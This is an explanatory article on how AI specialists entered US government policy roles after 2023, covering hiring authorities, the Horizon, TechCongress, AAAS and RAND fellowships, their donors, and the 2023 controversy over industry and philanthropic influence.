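# Talent pipelines into government AI policy roles since 2023

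## How people enter AI policy jobs in government

Talent pipelines into government AI policy bring people who know about artificial intelligence into legislatures, government departments and state testing bodies. They grew quickly in the United States and the United Kingdom from 2023. Some rely on public personnel rules that let agencies hire faster or borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Private donors fund others, mainly fellowships. In a fellowship, an outside body selects someone and usually pays them to work in a government office or think tank for a fixed term, usually one or two years. The office that directs the fellow's daily work is called the host office, and the match between fellow and office is called a placement. People disagree about how much influence the donors gain and whether short postings suit a technology that changes within months.

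### What the jobs involve

In the US Congress, personal office staff brief a single member, prepare questions for hearings and propose amendments, usually across several subjects. Their instructions can be vague. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that staff come to him knowing only that their boss wants to "do something on AI". Committee staff cover a narrower range of subjects and do most of the detailed drafting of bills.

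In Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*, two technologists describe spending a year in Congress. Lars Erik Schonander joined the Senate Small Business Committee and helped write proposals to renew a multibillion-dollar programme that funds research in small firms. Victoria Houed hoped to work on consumer protection but ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House, where in 2020 she worked on a bill to extend broadband. She found that a member's leadership post, committee seat and seniority mattered more than good ideas. If she is right, what a newcomer can achieve depends heavily on the host office.

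Agency officials write rules, guidance and purchasing terms, and advise the appointed heads who sign them. Researchers at testing institutes probe AI models for dangerous abilities and report what they find. One such institute is the UK's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which was founded in November 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Another is its counterpart in the US Commerce Department. In all these places, technical recruits normally draft, advise or test, while elected members, ministers and agency heads make the decisions.

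### The routes in

Members of Congress and committee chairs hire their own staff, outside the civil service. The table lists the other main routes in the United States.

| Route | Who selects | Who pays | Who supervises | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary civil service hiring | Agency manager, from a ranked list | Agency | Agency | Usually permanent, after probation |
| Direct hire | Agency manager, from any qualified applicants | Agency | Agency | Permanent or fixed-term |
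| Secondment from an agency to a House committee | Committee and agency, by agreement | Agency, unless the committee reimburses it | Committee | Up to 12 months |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act agreement | Agency and home organisation, by agreement | Either or both | Agency | Up to two years, then up to two more |
| Political appointment | President or agency head | Agency | Agency head or another senior official | Normally ends with the administration |
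| Fellowship paid from outside | Sponsor, then host office | Sponsor, usually | Host office | Usually one or two years |

**Ordinary and direct hire.** In ordinary hiring, an agency advertises a job, rates and ranks the applicants, gives military veterans preference and chooses from the top of the list. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency, can grant direct-hire authority under section 3304 of title 5 of the US Code when there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need. As OPM explains in *Direct Hire Authority*, the agency must still give public notice and check qualifications, but it may then hire any qualified applicant without applying ranking, veterans' preference or the "rule of three", which limited managers to the three top-ranked candidates. New hires normally serve a year's probation.

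In a memo on December 29, 2023, OPM authorized direct hire for AI jobs across the government, in support of President Biden's executive order on AI. The authority covers federal pay grades GS-9 to GS-15, from early-career specialists to senior experts, and lasts until December 31, 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that the same memo allowed temporary appointments outside the competitive system. In *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo issued two years later under the next administration, OPM official Veronica Hinton reminded agencies that they could still use direct hire.

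Direct hire suits engineers better than policy specialists. Three of the four job titles on OPM's list are computing posts. The fourth, management and program analyst, sounds like a policy job, but OPM requires that the AI work involve designing and developing systems. That appears to exclude analysts who understand AI models but whose job is to write policy about them.

A **secondment**, which US agencies call a detail, lends an existing employee to another office. The *Committees' Congressional Handbook* (2023) caps detailees at 10% of a House committee's permanent staff ceiling, rounded down, so a committee with a ceiling of 59 could borrow five people. The Committee on House Administration must approve each one in writing. The law provides for loans to committees but not to members' personal offices. In the Senate, the Rules Committee approves the loan, and the borrowed official signs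 the Ethics Committee's *Agreement to Comply with the Senate Code of Official Conduct* (2025).

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from state and local governments, universities, federally funded research centres and nonprofits, but not from ordinary AI companies. Agencies typically use it to bring in technical expertise or help with an urgent policy priority, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*. For a nonprofit to qualify, *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (eCFR, 2006) requires that one of its principal functions be advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities concerned with public management.

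A nonprofit needs certification from only one agency, and other agencies can rely on it. The agency, the lending organization and the employee then sign a written agreement, which does not need OPM's approval. OPM's guidance, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, lets the agency pay all, some or none of the cost. The employee must first have held a career position with the lending organization for at least 90 days. Students in research or teaching assistantships, including doctoral students, are not eligible.

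An expert on loan to an agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) may run a project and assign work but may not rate or discipline federal employees. The Office of Personnel Management tells agencies not to offer these experts permanent posts, because the programme is not meant for changing careers. The IPA, though quick to use, is therefore poor at building a lasting staff. An assignment ends automatically if the expert loses their job at the lending organisation.

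The president or an agency head chooses political appointees for their politics as well as their knowledge. Some top posts need Senate confirmation. Political appointment is the route most likely to lead to a job deciding policy, but appointees are also the most likely to lose their jobs after an election.

**Fellowships.** House members may not supplement their official budgets with private money or free labour. The House Ethics Committee makes an exception for fellows in its *House Ethics Manual* (2022) because it considers fellowships educational and primarily of benefit to the fellow. An organisation independent of any congressional office must run the programme. The member may choose or approve the fellow, but may not raise money for a programme that places fellows in the member's own office. The fellow's employer or sponsor continues to pay the salary.

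The host office may not give a fellow duties that benefit the sponsor. In the House Ethics Committee's example, a drug company pays for one of its scientists to spend a year working for the Science Committee. She may serve if she does not work on legislation that directly benefits the company. The Ethics Committee also concedes that it technically cannot enforce House rules against people who are not House employees, and it advises offices to get a promise of good conduct from them.

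Fellows are attractive to committee chairs because the Committee on House Administration does not count them against the staff ceiling and they receive no House benefits. A chair who has filled every permitted post can still add a specialist. This is in tension with the legal treatment of fellows as learners, since offices usually want a fellow who knows something they do not.

A senator who supervises someone paid from outside the Senate for more than four weeks, at eight or more hours a week, must file a public report stating who pays the worker and how much, and must file again each quarter. The form is the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025). The House has no similar rule, according to *Congress Amend House Rules on Congressional Fellows*, in which the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls for one.

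A programme that places fellows in agencies as well as Congress needs another legal basis for the agency placements. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) can provide one if the sponsor is an eligible nonprofit and the fellow meets the 90-day rule.

### Why governments lacked AI specialists

Pay is the most obvious reason. Many of the leading experts on advanced AI work for the companies that build it, and Transformer reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia offer salaries and stock that Congress could not match. Direct hire speeds up selection but doesn't change the pay scale. Agencies can use most recruitment incentives on their own authority, but Hinton notes that special salary rates and "critical pay" still need OPM's approval. The UK went further and exempted its AI institute from the usual civil service pay limits.

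Low pay deters some people more than others. TechCongress, a fellowship for technologists, had placed 140 people by February 2026, Roll Call reported. When Travis Moore, a former House staffer, was planning the programme in 2013 and 2014, most people he consulted in the technology industry doubted that anyone would give up a high salary to work in a congressional office. Giving up a salary for a year is a smaller sacrifice than giving it up for a career, so the number of placements is weak evidence of how many people would take a permanent government job on the same terms.

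Slow hiring makes the problem worse because applicants who already have a company offer must wait, and vetting adds to the delay. Background and security investigations can continue after a written offer, so OPM allows agencies to complete a direct hire after the authority has expired. OPM also accepts clearance requirements as evidence that a post is hard to fill.

Founders Pledge, which advises donors, says in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that less than 1% of AI PhD graduates enter government. It gives no year for the figure, which appears in its case for funding a fellowship programme. The figure is also a weak measure of the shortage, because it counts researchers who chose industry or a university, while many AI policy jobs need someone who can read the research and draft a clause, with or without a doctorate.

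### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own technical staff in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. At the time, members were more worried about the executive branch's expertise than about industry's. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, quotes Representative Chuck Mosher's complaint that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". In 1963, Senator Edward Bartlett had objected that committees took their expert advice from the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money.

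Committee leaders requested studies from the Office of Technology Assessment, and a politically balanced board of 12 legislators approved them. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in 23 years. By 1995 it had a budget of $22 million and around 200 staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. Transformer puts that budget at $45 million in today's money.

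A new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 as part of a drive to shrink government. The House first voted to move the work to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million. In the Senate, Ernest Hollings tried to save the office but lost by 54 votes to 45, and House and Senate negotiators then agreed to end it, as COSSA, an association of social science bodies, reported in *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). Opponents argued above all that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. Some also found its reports slow, costly or biased. Congress never repealed the law that founded the office, so it could revive the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million to do so in 2019, but the final act left the money out. As of June 2026, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) regulation still listed the office among the federal agencies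 that may borrow staff.

Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames the closure for leaving lawmakers dependent on the technology industry for technical advice. The closure did remove an independent source of advice, but the office might not have met the need that fellows now meet. It mainly produced commissioned studies, which critics said arrived too late for the legislative calendar, while a specialist on a committee's staff can answer a question the same day.

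Part of the work passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team of 49 analysts, which it planned to expand to 140. The team has since passed 100 staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program*. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), the team had published 32 assessments and 53 two-page explainers by March 2025, and gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024.

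In her testimony to the Senate, Acting Comptroller General Orice Williams Brown listed three generative AI assessments among the team's finished and current work. She also planned for 3,210 staff across GAO, 10.2% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024, in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026). That leaves little room for the team to reach 140 staff. Its remit is also wider than OTA's was, since it audits federal science programmes as well as advising on new technology.

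### Earlier fellowship models

Lending experts to government is a much older practice than the AI fellowships. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress since the 1970s, and later extended its fellowships to federal agencies. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health philanthropy, brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year, and Moore modelled TechCongress on that programme, Roll Call reported. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), founded in 2019 with philanthropic money, instead study AI and national security from a research centre in Washington, close to the officials who might use their work or hire them.

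## The first AI fellowships in Washington, 2022–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year AI had become a major subject in Congress. *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025) describes nine private forums on AI that the Senate held in autumn 2023. Each brought in 20 or more experts, whereas an ordinary committee hearing has about three witnesses.

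Some of the fellowships that supplied offices with AI specialists were much older than the recent interest in AI. TechCongress and the AAAS had sent technologists and scientists to Congress for years. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, started a fellowship in AI and biotechnology policy in 2021, which became the Horizon Fellowship. Applications for its second class closed in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out.

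### Horizon

Remco Zwetsloot, co-founder and executive director of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, traces the idea for a fellowship to 2019, when he was helping to hire staff for CSET, the Georgetown research centre. He met many people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, which made them risky to hire. He says in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them some AI. He wanted to send the technical candidates somewhere for training but knew of few programmes. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to incubate a trial fellowship, which Zwetsloot says he ran independently. Horizon became a separate nonprofit around late 2022.

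The fellowships' stated purpose changed over time. In its first call for applicants, Open Philanthropy hoped to build a community working at the intersection of US policy and its own "longtermism-motivated work". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. By 2023, Zwetsloot was describing Horizon as an organisation that takes no policy positions and exists to fill talent gaps.

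Open Philanthropy offered the first class three tracks. Executive branch fellows would write and edit policy documents, brief colleagues and coordinate between agencies. Congressional fellows would draft legislation, prepare for hearings and build coalitions, usually across a broad range of subjects. Think tank fellows would do research and publish it. All but the most junior applicants needed several years' experience and demonstrated expertise in AI, biosecurity or a related technology, but not a background in policy.

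The think tank track had the highest academic standards, with a strong preference for a doctorate or another terminal degree. For congressional placements, any graduate degree was a plus, and Open Philanthropy looked for people who liked working fast and could handle politics. Recent graduates could apply only as junior fellows at think tanks. Green card holders were eligible but might not be able to take posts that required a security clearance.

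Applicants to Horizon's first class sent a CV, a personal statement, a short essay and a statement of motivation. The think tank track also required a writing sample. Horizon later tested applicants more directly. Its 2026 call, reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), lists written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test.

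In 2022 most of Horizon's class trained part-time for eight weeks, at about seven hours a week, and spent one weekend together in Washington. They could keep their jobs or continue their degrees during the training. Fellows on the congressional track instead began with three weeks of paid, full-time training in Washington, which Horizon ran with a partner organisation. By November 2023 Horizon had moved to roughly ten weeks of part-time, mostly virtual training. Fellows learned who the main players in policy were, practised writing for policymakers and heard talks by people who had worked in government.

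Ten weeks at seven hours a week is about 70 hours, less than two ordinary working weeks. That is enough to learn how a bill moves through Congress and what a briefing memo looks like. Fellows presumably learned most of the job from their host offices.

Horizon fellows find their own host offices. In the 2022 design, staff helped each fellow draw up a shortlist, introduced them to hiring managers and coached them for interviews, and the host decided whether to accept them. Fellows on the think tank and executive branch tracks had two months after training to find a host, and those on the congressional track had three weeks. Anyone who did not find one in time had to leave the programme.

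Horizon now claims a matching rate of nearly 100% and says that most fellows get several offers. Published lists of fellows cannot confirm the matching rate, because under the 2022 rules people officially became fellows only once they had a host, so anyone who dropped out earlier would not be listed. Calculating the rate requires the number of people who began training.

In late 2023, most Horizon fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 a year plus a stipend for health insurance. Junior fellows earned $70,000. Zwetsloot said the salary should be high enough that nobody turns the fellowship down because of it, but not so high that it attracts people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

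A placement lasts one or two years, and fellows can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in government, or the reverse. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that the fellow and the host decided together what the fellow would work on. According to the 2026 call, the host organisation fully supervises and directs the work. Either way, Horizon has no formal say over daily tasks. It has more influence earlier, when it chooses the fellows, trains them and introduces them to offices.

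**The first class.** Open Philanthropy named 15 fellows in 2022, ten working on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and two to Congress. Of the AI fellows, only three worked in government:

- Lisa Einstein, who had studied AI and international policy at Stanford, went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.
- Max Katz, an astrophysicist who had worked for Nvidia, joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office and supported the Senate AI Caucus.
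- Julia Pan, who had helped startups sell to the government, joined the Senate Commerce Subcommittee on Space and Science.

The first class of 15 fellows did more to staff think tanks than government, so not all of them should be counted as government AI staff. The think tank placements may still have been useful preparation, since those fellows could move into government for a second year.

Fellows' work also varied more than the programme's origins might suggest. Zwetsloot's examples include auditing AI tools for equity and studying technology infrastructure in Africa. One fellow helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' free COVID test and mask programme. *Applications are now open for the 2025 Horizon Fellowship cohort* lists later hosts including the White House, the Defense and Commerce departments and House members' offices.

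### TechCongress

TechCongress places people only in Congress, apart from one later scheme for federal agencies. Travis Moore founded it after struggling with a cybersecurity bill, the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, while he was legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman. Nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, so he asked a large technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable" (Bordelon, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, Politico, 2023).

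Moore wanted generalists. He told Politico that it was a "red flag" when applicants said they wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. Horizon, by contrast, looked for expertise in particular technologies. Moore's approach suits a personal office better, because a member's staff must handle whatever issues arise, and a fellow who knows only AI may be idle for part of the year. A committee drafting an AI bill might reasonably prefer a specialist.

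In its early years, TechCongress looked for people with science or engineering degrees or experience, according to *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Khan, 2026). It later admitted journalists, geneticists, economists and public health researchers as technology began to affect more areas of policy. Applicants write essays and a policy memo, complete several rounds of interviews and have their references checked. Khan, who manages the programme's outreach, calls the fellowship "essentially, a master's in Congress".

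TechCongress fellows, like Horizon's, meet a range of offices before choosing one. Offices wanted these fellows well before ChatGPT. When Open Philanthropy designed its own programme, it noted that each selected TechCongress fellow had received seven placement offers in 2020.

TechCongress fellows' work shifted toward AI between 2022 and 2023. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists the first 2022 class, including Ben Swartz, who covered digital platforms and data privacy for Senator Alex Padilla, and Christian Perez, who worked on Medicaid data for Senator Bill Cassidy. A second announcement, also titled *Where They're Serving*, reports that Zeena Nisar of the June 2022 class joined the House Foreign Affairs Committee to work on biotechnology, China and export controls. A year later, Wes Hurd joined the majority staff of a House Science subcommittee to work on AI research and standards,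 quantum computing and cybersecurity, according to TechCongress' *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023). By December 2023, other fellows were working on AI policy for the Senate Commerce Committee and for Senator John Thune, then the second-ranking Senate Republican.

Although Moore preferred generalists, TechCongress created an AI programme. After President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave agencies a long list of AI tasks, TechCongress opened a separate fellowship to help them, which it describes in *AI Security Fellowship*.

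### The AAAS rapid response group

The AAAS rarely built a fellowship around a single issue, but it did so for AI in 2023. At a dinner that July, Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was then advising OpenAI, pointed out to AAAS chief executive Sudip Parikh that the association admitted only one class of fellows a year. If it waited for the next class, in September 2024, Congress would have no AI specialists from the AAAS while it was debating its first major AI bills. Parikh agreed to add a small AI group at once. Companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google paid part of the cost.

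The AAAS sent out its call for fellows on July 21, 2023, with applications due August 5 and fellowships starting September 1. Ahearn forwarded it to a mailing list for linguistic anthropologists the same day (*Urgent*, 2023). Candidates needed a doctorate, a master's degree with three years' experience, or a bachelor's degree with five. The AAAS wanted economists, psychologists and political scientists as well as computer scientists and engineers.

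About 130 people applied and the AAAS chose six, according to Oregon State University. All six went to the Senate, and five had doctorates. They joined the Banking Committee and the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly. Heinrich and Rounds were two of the three senators Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on most for AI legislation, and both already had fellows from the programme that Open Philanthropy funded.

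The application figures suggest that funded places were scarcer than willing people. The AAAS attracted more than 20 applicants for each AI post in 15 days, in the middle of summer. Congressional offices also wanted more fellows. Wagstaff (2026), in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, counts 36 AAAS congressional fellows for about 90 openings. Neither figure is conclusive, because not every applicant was suitable and offices lose little by requesting a fellow whose salary someone else pays. Still, with more funding, the AAAS could probably have placed a larger AI group.

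The AAAS repeated the AI group in 2024–25, when its choices included Dan Turner-Evans, a neuroscientist at UC Santa Cruz.

### One fellow's route into the Senate

Kiri Wagstaff was one of the six fellows in the 2023 group. She has a doctorate in computer science and had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where she applied machine learning to space exploration and worked on the Mars rover Opportunity. In 2023 she was teaching a machine learning course at Oregon State University.

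Her timeline of the move starts on July 31, five days before the application deadline. A panel interviewed her over Zoom on August 15. The AAAS offered her the job on August 18, and she flew to Washington on August 30, which left her 12 days to arrange a year on the other side of the country. Such a short timetable favours people whose employers are flexible and whose families can move or manage without them.

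Congressional fellows normally arrive without knowing which office they will join. The American Physical Society's fellows usually attend a two-week orientation, interview on Capitol Hill, and then choose an office (Johnson, 2023). A climate scientist sponsored by the American Geophysical Union for a similar fellowship spoke to more than a dozen offices before choosing Heinrich's (AGU, 2024).

Scientists have to present themselves differently in these interviews than they would to a university. AAAS's *Finding the Right Fit* advises fellows to describe their research in two sentences and then connect it to something the office is working on. It also suggests asking how much freedom they would have to pursue their own interests, because an office's priorities can change suddenly and fellows often work on unfamiliar subjects.

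The AI group was in place by October. Wagstaff joined the office of Senator Kelly, a former astronaut, where she assessed AI bills from a technical standpoint, attended hearings, met with companies, constituents and federal agencies, and trained staff to use AI. Although she had been recruited urgently for her knowledge of AI, she also worked on aviation and commercial space legislation.

Her term ran to August 2024. Kelly's office then took another AAAS AI fellow, K. Joel Berry, a retired professor of mechanical engineering whom DiTusa interviewed in *Dr. Berry Goes to Washington*. The office still had technical advice, but Berry had to learn from scratch how the Senate works.

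### RAND

RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the US government, used its fellowship to train policy researchers. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* dates the gift that launched the programme to April 2023. Fellows did independent research on technology and security under RAND mentors, according to the online job listing *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*. A later version of the listing gives the usual term as six months, renewable for up to three years. Undergraduates and mid-career professionals could both apply, and fellows could work part-time.

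RAND both sponsored and hosted its fellows, so they were not matched with an outside office. The program suits people who cannot move to Washington, or who want to test their interest in policy before leaving a job. It gives them less experience of government than a year in a Senate office would, and it does not by itself place them on a government staff.

### How many people the programmes placed

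The table gives figures for the period to the end of 2024. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Programme | Fellows | Pay | Length | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy fellowship, later Horizon | 15 in 2022, per Open Philanthropy | $105,000; junior fellows $70,000 (November 2023, per The Chronicle of Philanthropy) | 12 months, renewable to 24; junior fellows 6, renewable to 12 (2022 class, per Open Philanthropy) | Agencies, Congress and think tanks |
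| TechCongress | 24 planned for 2023, per TechCongress; nearly 100 from its founding to December 2023, per Bordelon | – | One year, per Roll Call in 2026 | Members' offices and committees |
| AAAS AI group | 6 in 2023–24, per Oregon State University | – | About one year, to August 2024, per Oregon State University | Five senators' offices and one Senate committee (December 2023, per Bordelon) |
| RAND | – | – | Usually 6 months, renewable up to three years, per *Technology and Security Policy Fellows* (undated) | RAND itself |

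These numbers cannot simply be added together. The TechCongress total covers eight years and every kind of technology policy. It also includes junior posts. TechCongress' *Announcing Our 2022 Fellows* introduced a class of both fellows and "scholars", its name for people earlier in their careers. The six AI fellows were part of an AAAS class of 276 spread across the federal government.

Some people also took part in more than one programme. Joseph Keller, whom Open Philanthropy supported at the Brookings Institution in 2022, had already been an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation, so adding together the two programmes' all-time placement totals would count him twice.

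Horizon's figures need particular care because it also helps people who never become fellows. Zwetsloot said that by November 2023 it had reached "a few hundred people" in about a year through workshops, campus talks and career coaching. Some of them may have found government jobs as a result, but Horizon did not place them or pay their salaries. A total that includes them will be far larger than the number of fellows who worked in a government office.

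## Who pays for the fellows, and the dispute over influence

The largest named donor to Washington's new AI fellowships is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It makes these grants on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Technology companies helped pay for the AAAS's AI group, and older foundations such as Ford and Knight support TechCongress. Politico began reporting on the fellows' funding in autumn 2023, and critics have since accused the donors of buying influence over AI policy.

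### Horizon's donors

Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended $2,869,940 in January 2022 for the first class of fellows. The money went to individual fellows, some of their host organisations and the costs of running the programme. The same grant appears in Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022), so adding the two funders' records would count it twice.

Once Horizon became a separate charity, it had to file public tax returns. These figures come from Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes them.

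| Year | Revenue | Spending | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.9 million | $0.2 million | $11.8 million |
| 2023 | $4.4 million | $4.2 million | $11.9 million |
| 2024 | $13.1 million | $5.2 million | $20.0 million |

Grantable, a database built from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon over the same three years. That is too high, because Horizon's entire revenue was $29.4 million. The most likely source of the error is a $6.5 million grant that Grantable lists as coming from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022. The foundation manages donor-advised funds, which let donors give it money, take the tax deduction immediately and later recommend which charities should receive the money. Tax records show the foundation as the giver and leave out the donor.

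Horizon's 2022 accounts cannot include that grant. Horizon took in $11,937,990 that year, which is the sum of $11,837,990 from Good Ventures and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Grantable dates the Good Ventures grant to 2023, but another line on Horizon's 2022 return suggests that Horizon booked it in 2022. US charities must report how far each large private donor's gifts exceed 2% of the charity's total support. Horizon reported $11,599,230, exactly the figure that a single gift of $11,837,990 would produce.

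The Silicon Valley grant doesn't fit in the later years either, because the other listed grants account for all but about $5.8 million of Horizon's 2023 and 2024 revenue. Grantable may have counted some money twice or recorded a grant wrongly.

Good Ventures supplied about 40% of Horizon's revenue from 2022 to 2024. That money alone could have covered all of Horizon's spending in those three years, which totaled $9.7 million. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had always planned for Open Philanthropy to be one of several funders. He said Horizon had to raise money widely to survive after the launch grants. The Chronicle named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation among its other supporters.

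By 2024, most of Horizon's revenue formally came from other donors. The National Philanthropic Trust gave $7.5 million and Vanguard Charitable gave $3.4 million, together more than four-fifths of that year's revenue. Both manage donor-advised funds, so the public cannot tell who was behind the gifts or whether they included any of Horizon's earlier donors.

Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, a directory of funding sources. This is consistent with the grants on record, which all come from foundations or other charities. The policy would still let an executive or investor at an AI company give through a donor-advised fund, since the money would not come from the company.

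Horizon also funds other organisations that place experts in government. Impala, another database of nonprofit finances, lists $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the AAAS. Adding up the income of all the fellowship programmes would count this money twice as well.

### Who funds the other programmes

TechCongress relies on a broader set of foundations. Its seed funding came from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a partnership led by the Ford Foundation, according to *TechCongress Foundation*, a profile by InfluenceWatch, a website critical of left-leaning nonprofits. Ford has remained a major donor. Ford Foundation's *General support to manage a Congressional Innovation Fellows program* (2023) records one grant, and its *General support and core support for organizational strengthening* (2025) records a much larger one that runs until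 March 2029.

Knight Foundation's *TechCongress to place more technologists in Congress* announced $2.25 million in 2022, and Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists two smaller grants. According to Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* (2024), the programme ultimately aims to persuade both parties to hire technical staff themselves. If it succeeded, Congress would need fewer fellows.

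Open Philanthropy gave RAND $18.5 million in three gifts, to be spent at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny. The first, in April 2023, launched RAND's fellowship, according to Good Ventures. A larger gift followed that October (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, 2023), and a third in April 2024 (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, 2024). Matheny divided the first and third gifts between policy training and a research fund, so the total overstates what RAND spent on fellows, though the grant records don't show by how much.

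Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia paid for about 35% of the AAAS's AI group. Foundations, other nonprofits and individuals covered the rest, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. Google and OpenAI had never before funded one of the AAAS's technology programmes.

The table lists the main grants on record since 2022. It leaves out the doubtful Silicon Valley grant and gifts to Horizon under $75,000.

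| Recipient | Funder | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Horizon class | Open Philanthropy | 2022 | $2,869,940 |
| Horizon | Good Ventures | 2022 in Horizon's accounts; 2023 in Grantable | $11,837,990 |
| Horizon | Open Philanthropy Action Fund | 2022 | $100,000 |
| Horizon | Guardian of Angels Foundation | 2023–24 | $250,000 |
| Horizon | National Philanthropic Trust | 2024 | $7,527,232 |
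| Horizon | Vanguard Charitable | 2024 | $3,398,603 |
| Horizon | Daffy Charitable Fund | 2024 | $300,000 |
| Horizon | Giving What We Can USA | 2024 | $104,741 |
| Horizon | Packard Foundation | 2024 | $75,000 |
| TechCongress | Knight Foundation | 2022 | $2,250,000 |
| TechCongress | Ford Foundation | 2023 | $615,000 |
| TechCongress | Packard Foundation | 2023 | $450,000 |
| TechCongress | Hewlett Foundation | 2024 | $250,000 |
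| TechCongress | Ford Foundation | 2025 | $4,325,000 |
| TechCongress | Packard Foundation | 2026 | $450,000 |
| RAND | Good Ventures | April 2023 | $5,500,000 |
| RAND | Open Philanthropy | October 2023 | $10,500,000 |
| RAND | Good Ventures | April 2024 | $2,500,000 |

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that works mainly with conservatives, trains people who already have government jobs. According to Transformer, it runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff from Congress and the administration. It also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Donors to such programmes can affect what officials learn without paying their salaries.

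### Politico's reports in 2023

Politico reported on Silicon Valley's influence over the British government's AI plans in September 2023, and on the Washington fellowships in October. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators closest to Schumer on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

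Critics quoted by Politico feared that these fellows would focus Congress on the distant dangers of AI instead of rules that would restrict companies now. Lazzaro went further and accused Open Philanthropy of "covertly" wielding influence. But in 2022 Open Philanthropy published the names, backgrounds and host offices of all 15 fellows in the first class, which is hard to reconcile with that accusation. Still, few people outside the field had reason to look for this information, and a constituent who met a senator's AI adviser would not have known who paid the adviser's salary.

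Lazzaro also attributed the arrangement to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but that act covers placements in federal agencies, not those in House offices.

Zwetsloot answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy that November. He said Horizon turns away donors who want to influence particular policy outcomes. He also rejected the idea that people from AI companies would naturally protect their former employers, since some had become critical of the companies after seeing how they worked.

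In December 2023 Politico reported on the corporate money behind the AAAS fellows. Google, IBM and OpenAI said they wanted to help Congress understand the technology. The AAAS said companies had no say in whom it hired or where the fellows worked, but acknowledged that it was unusual for leading AI companies to provide such a large share of a programme's funding. Mundie, the former Microsoft executive who had suggested the group, said he acted on his own initiative and had not discussed the plan with any company he worked for. But he told "friends" about it and contributed a small amount himself.

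Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected to the whole arrangement, arguing that people whose pay comes from an industry, even indirectly, have a conflict of interest when they work in offices that write laws affecting it. His objection would apply even if all six AAAS fellows had given fair advice, because the public has no easy way to check whether they had.

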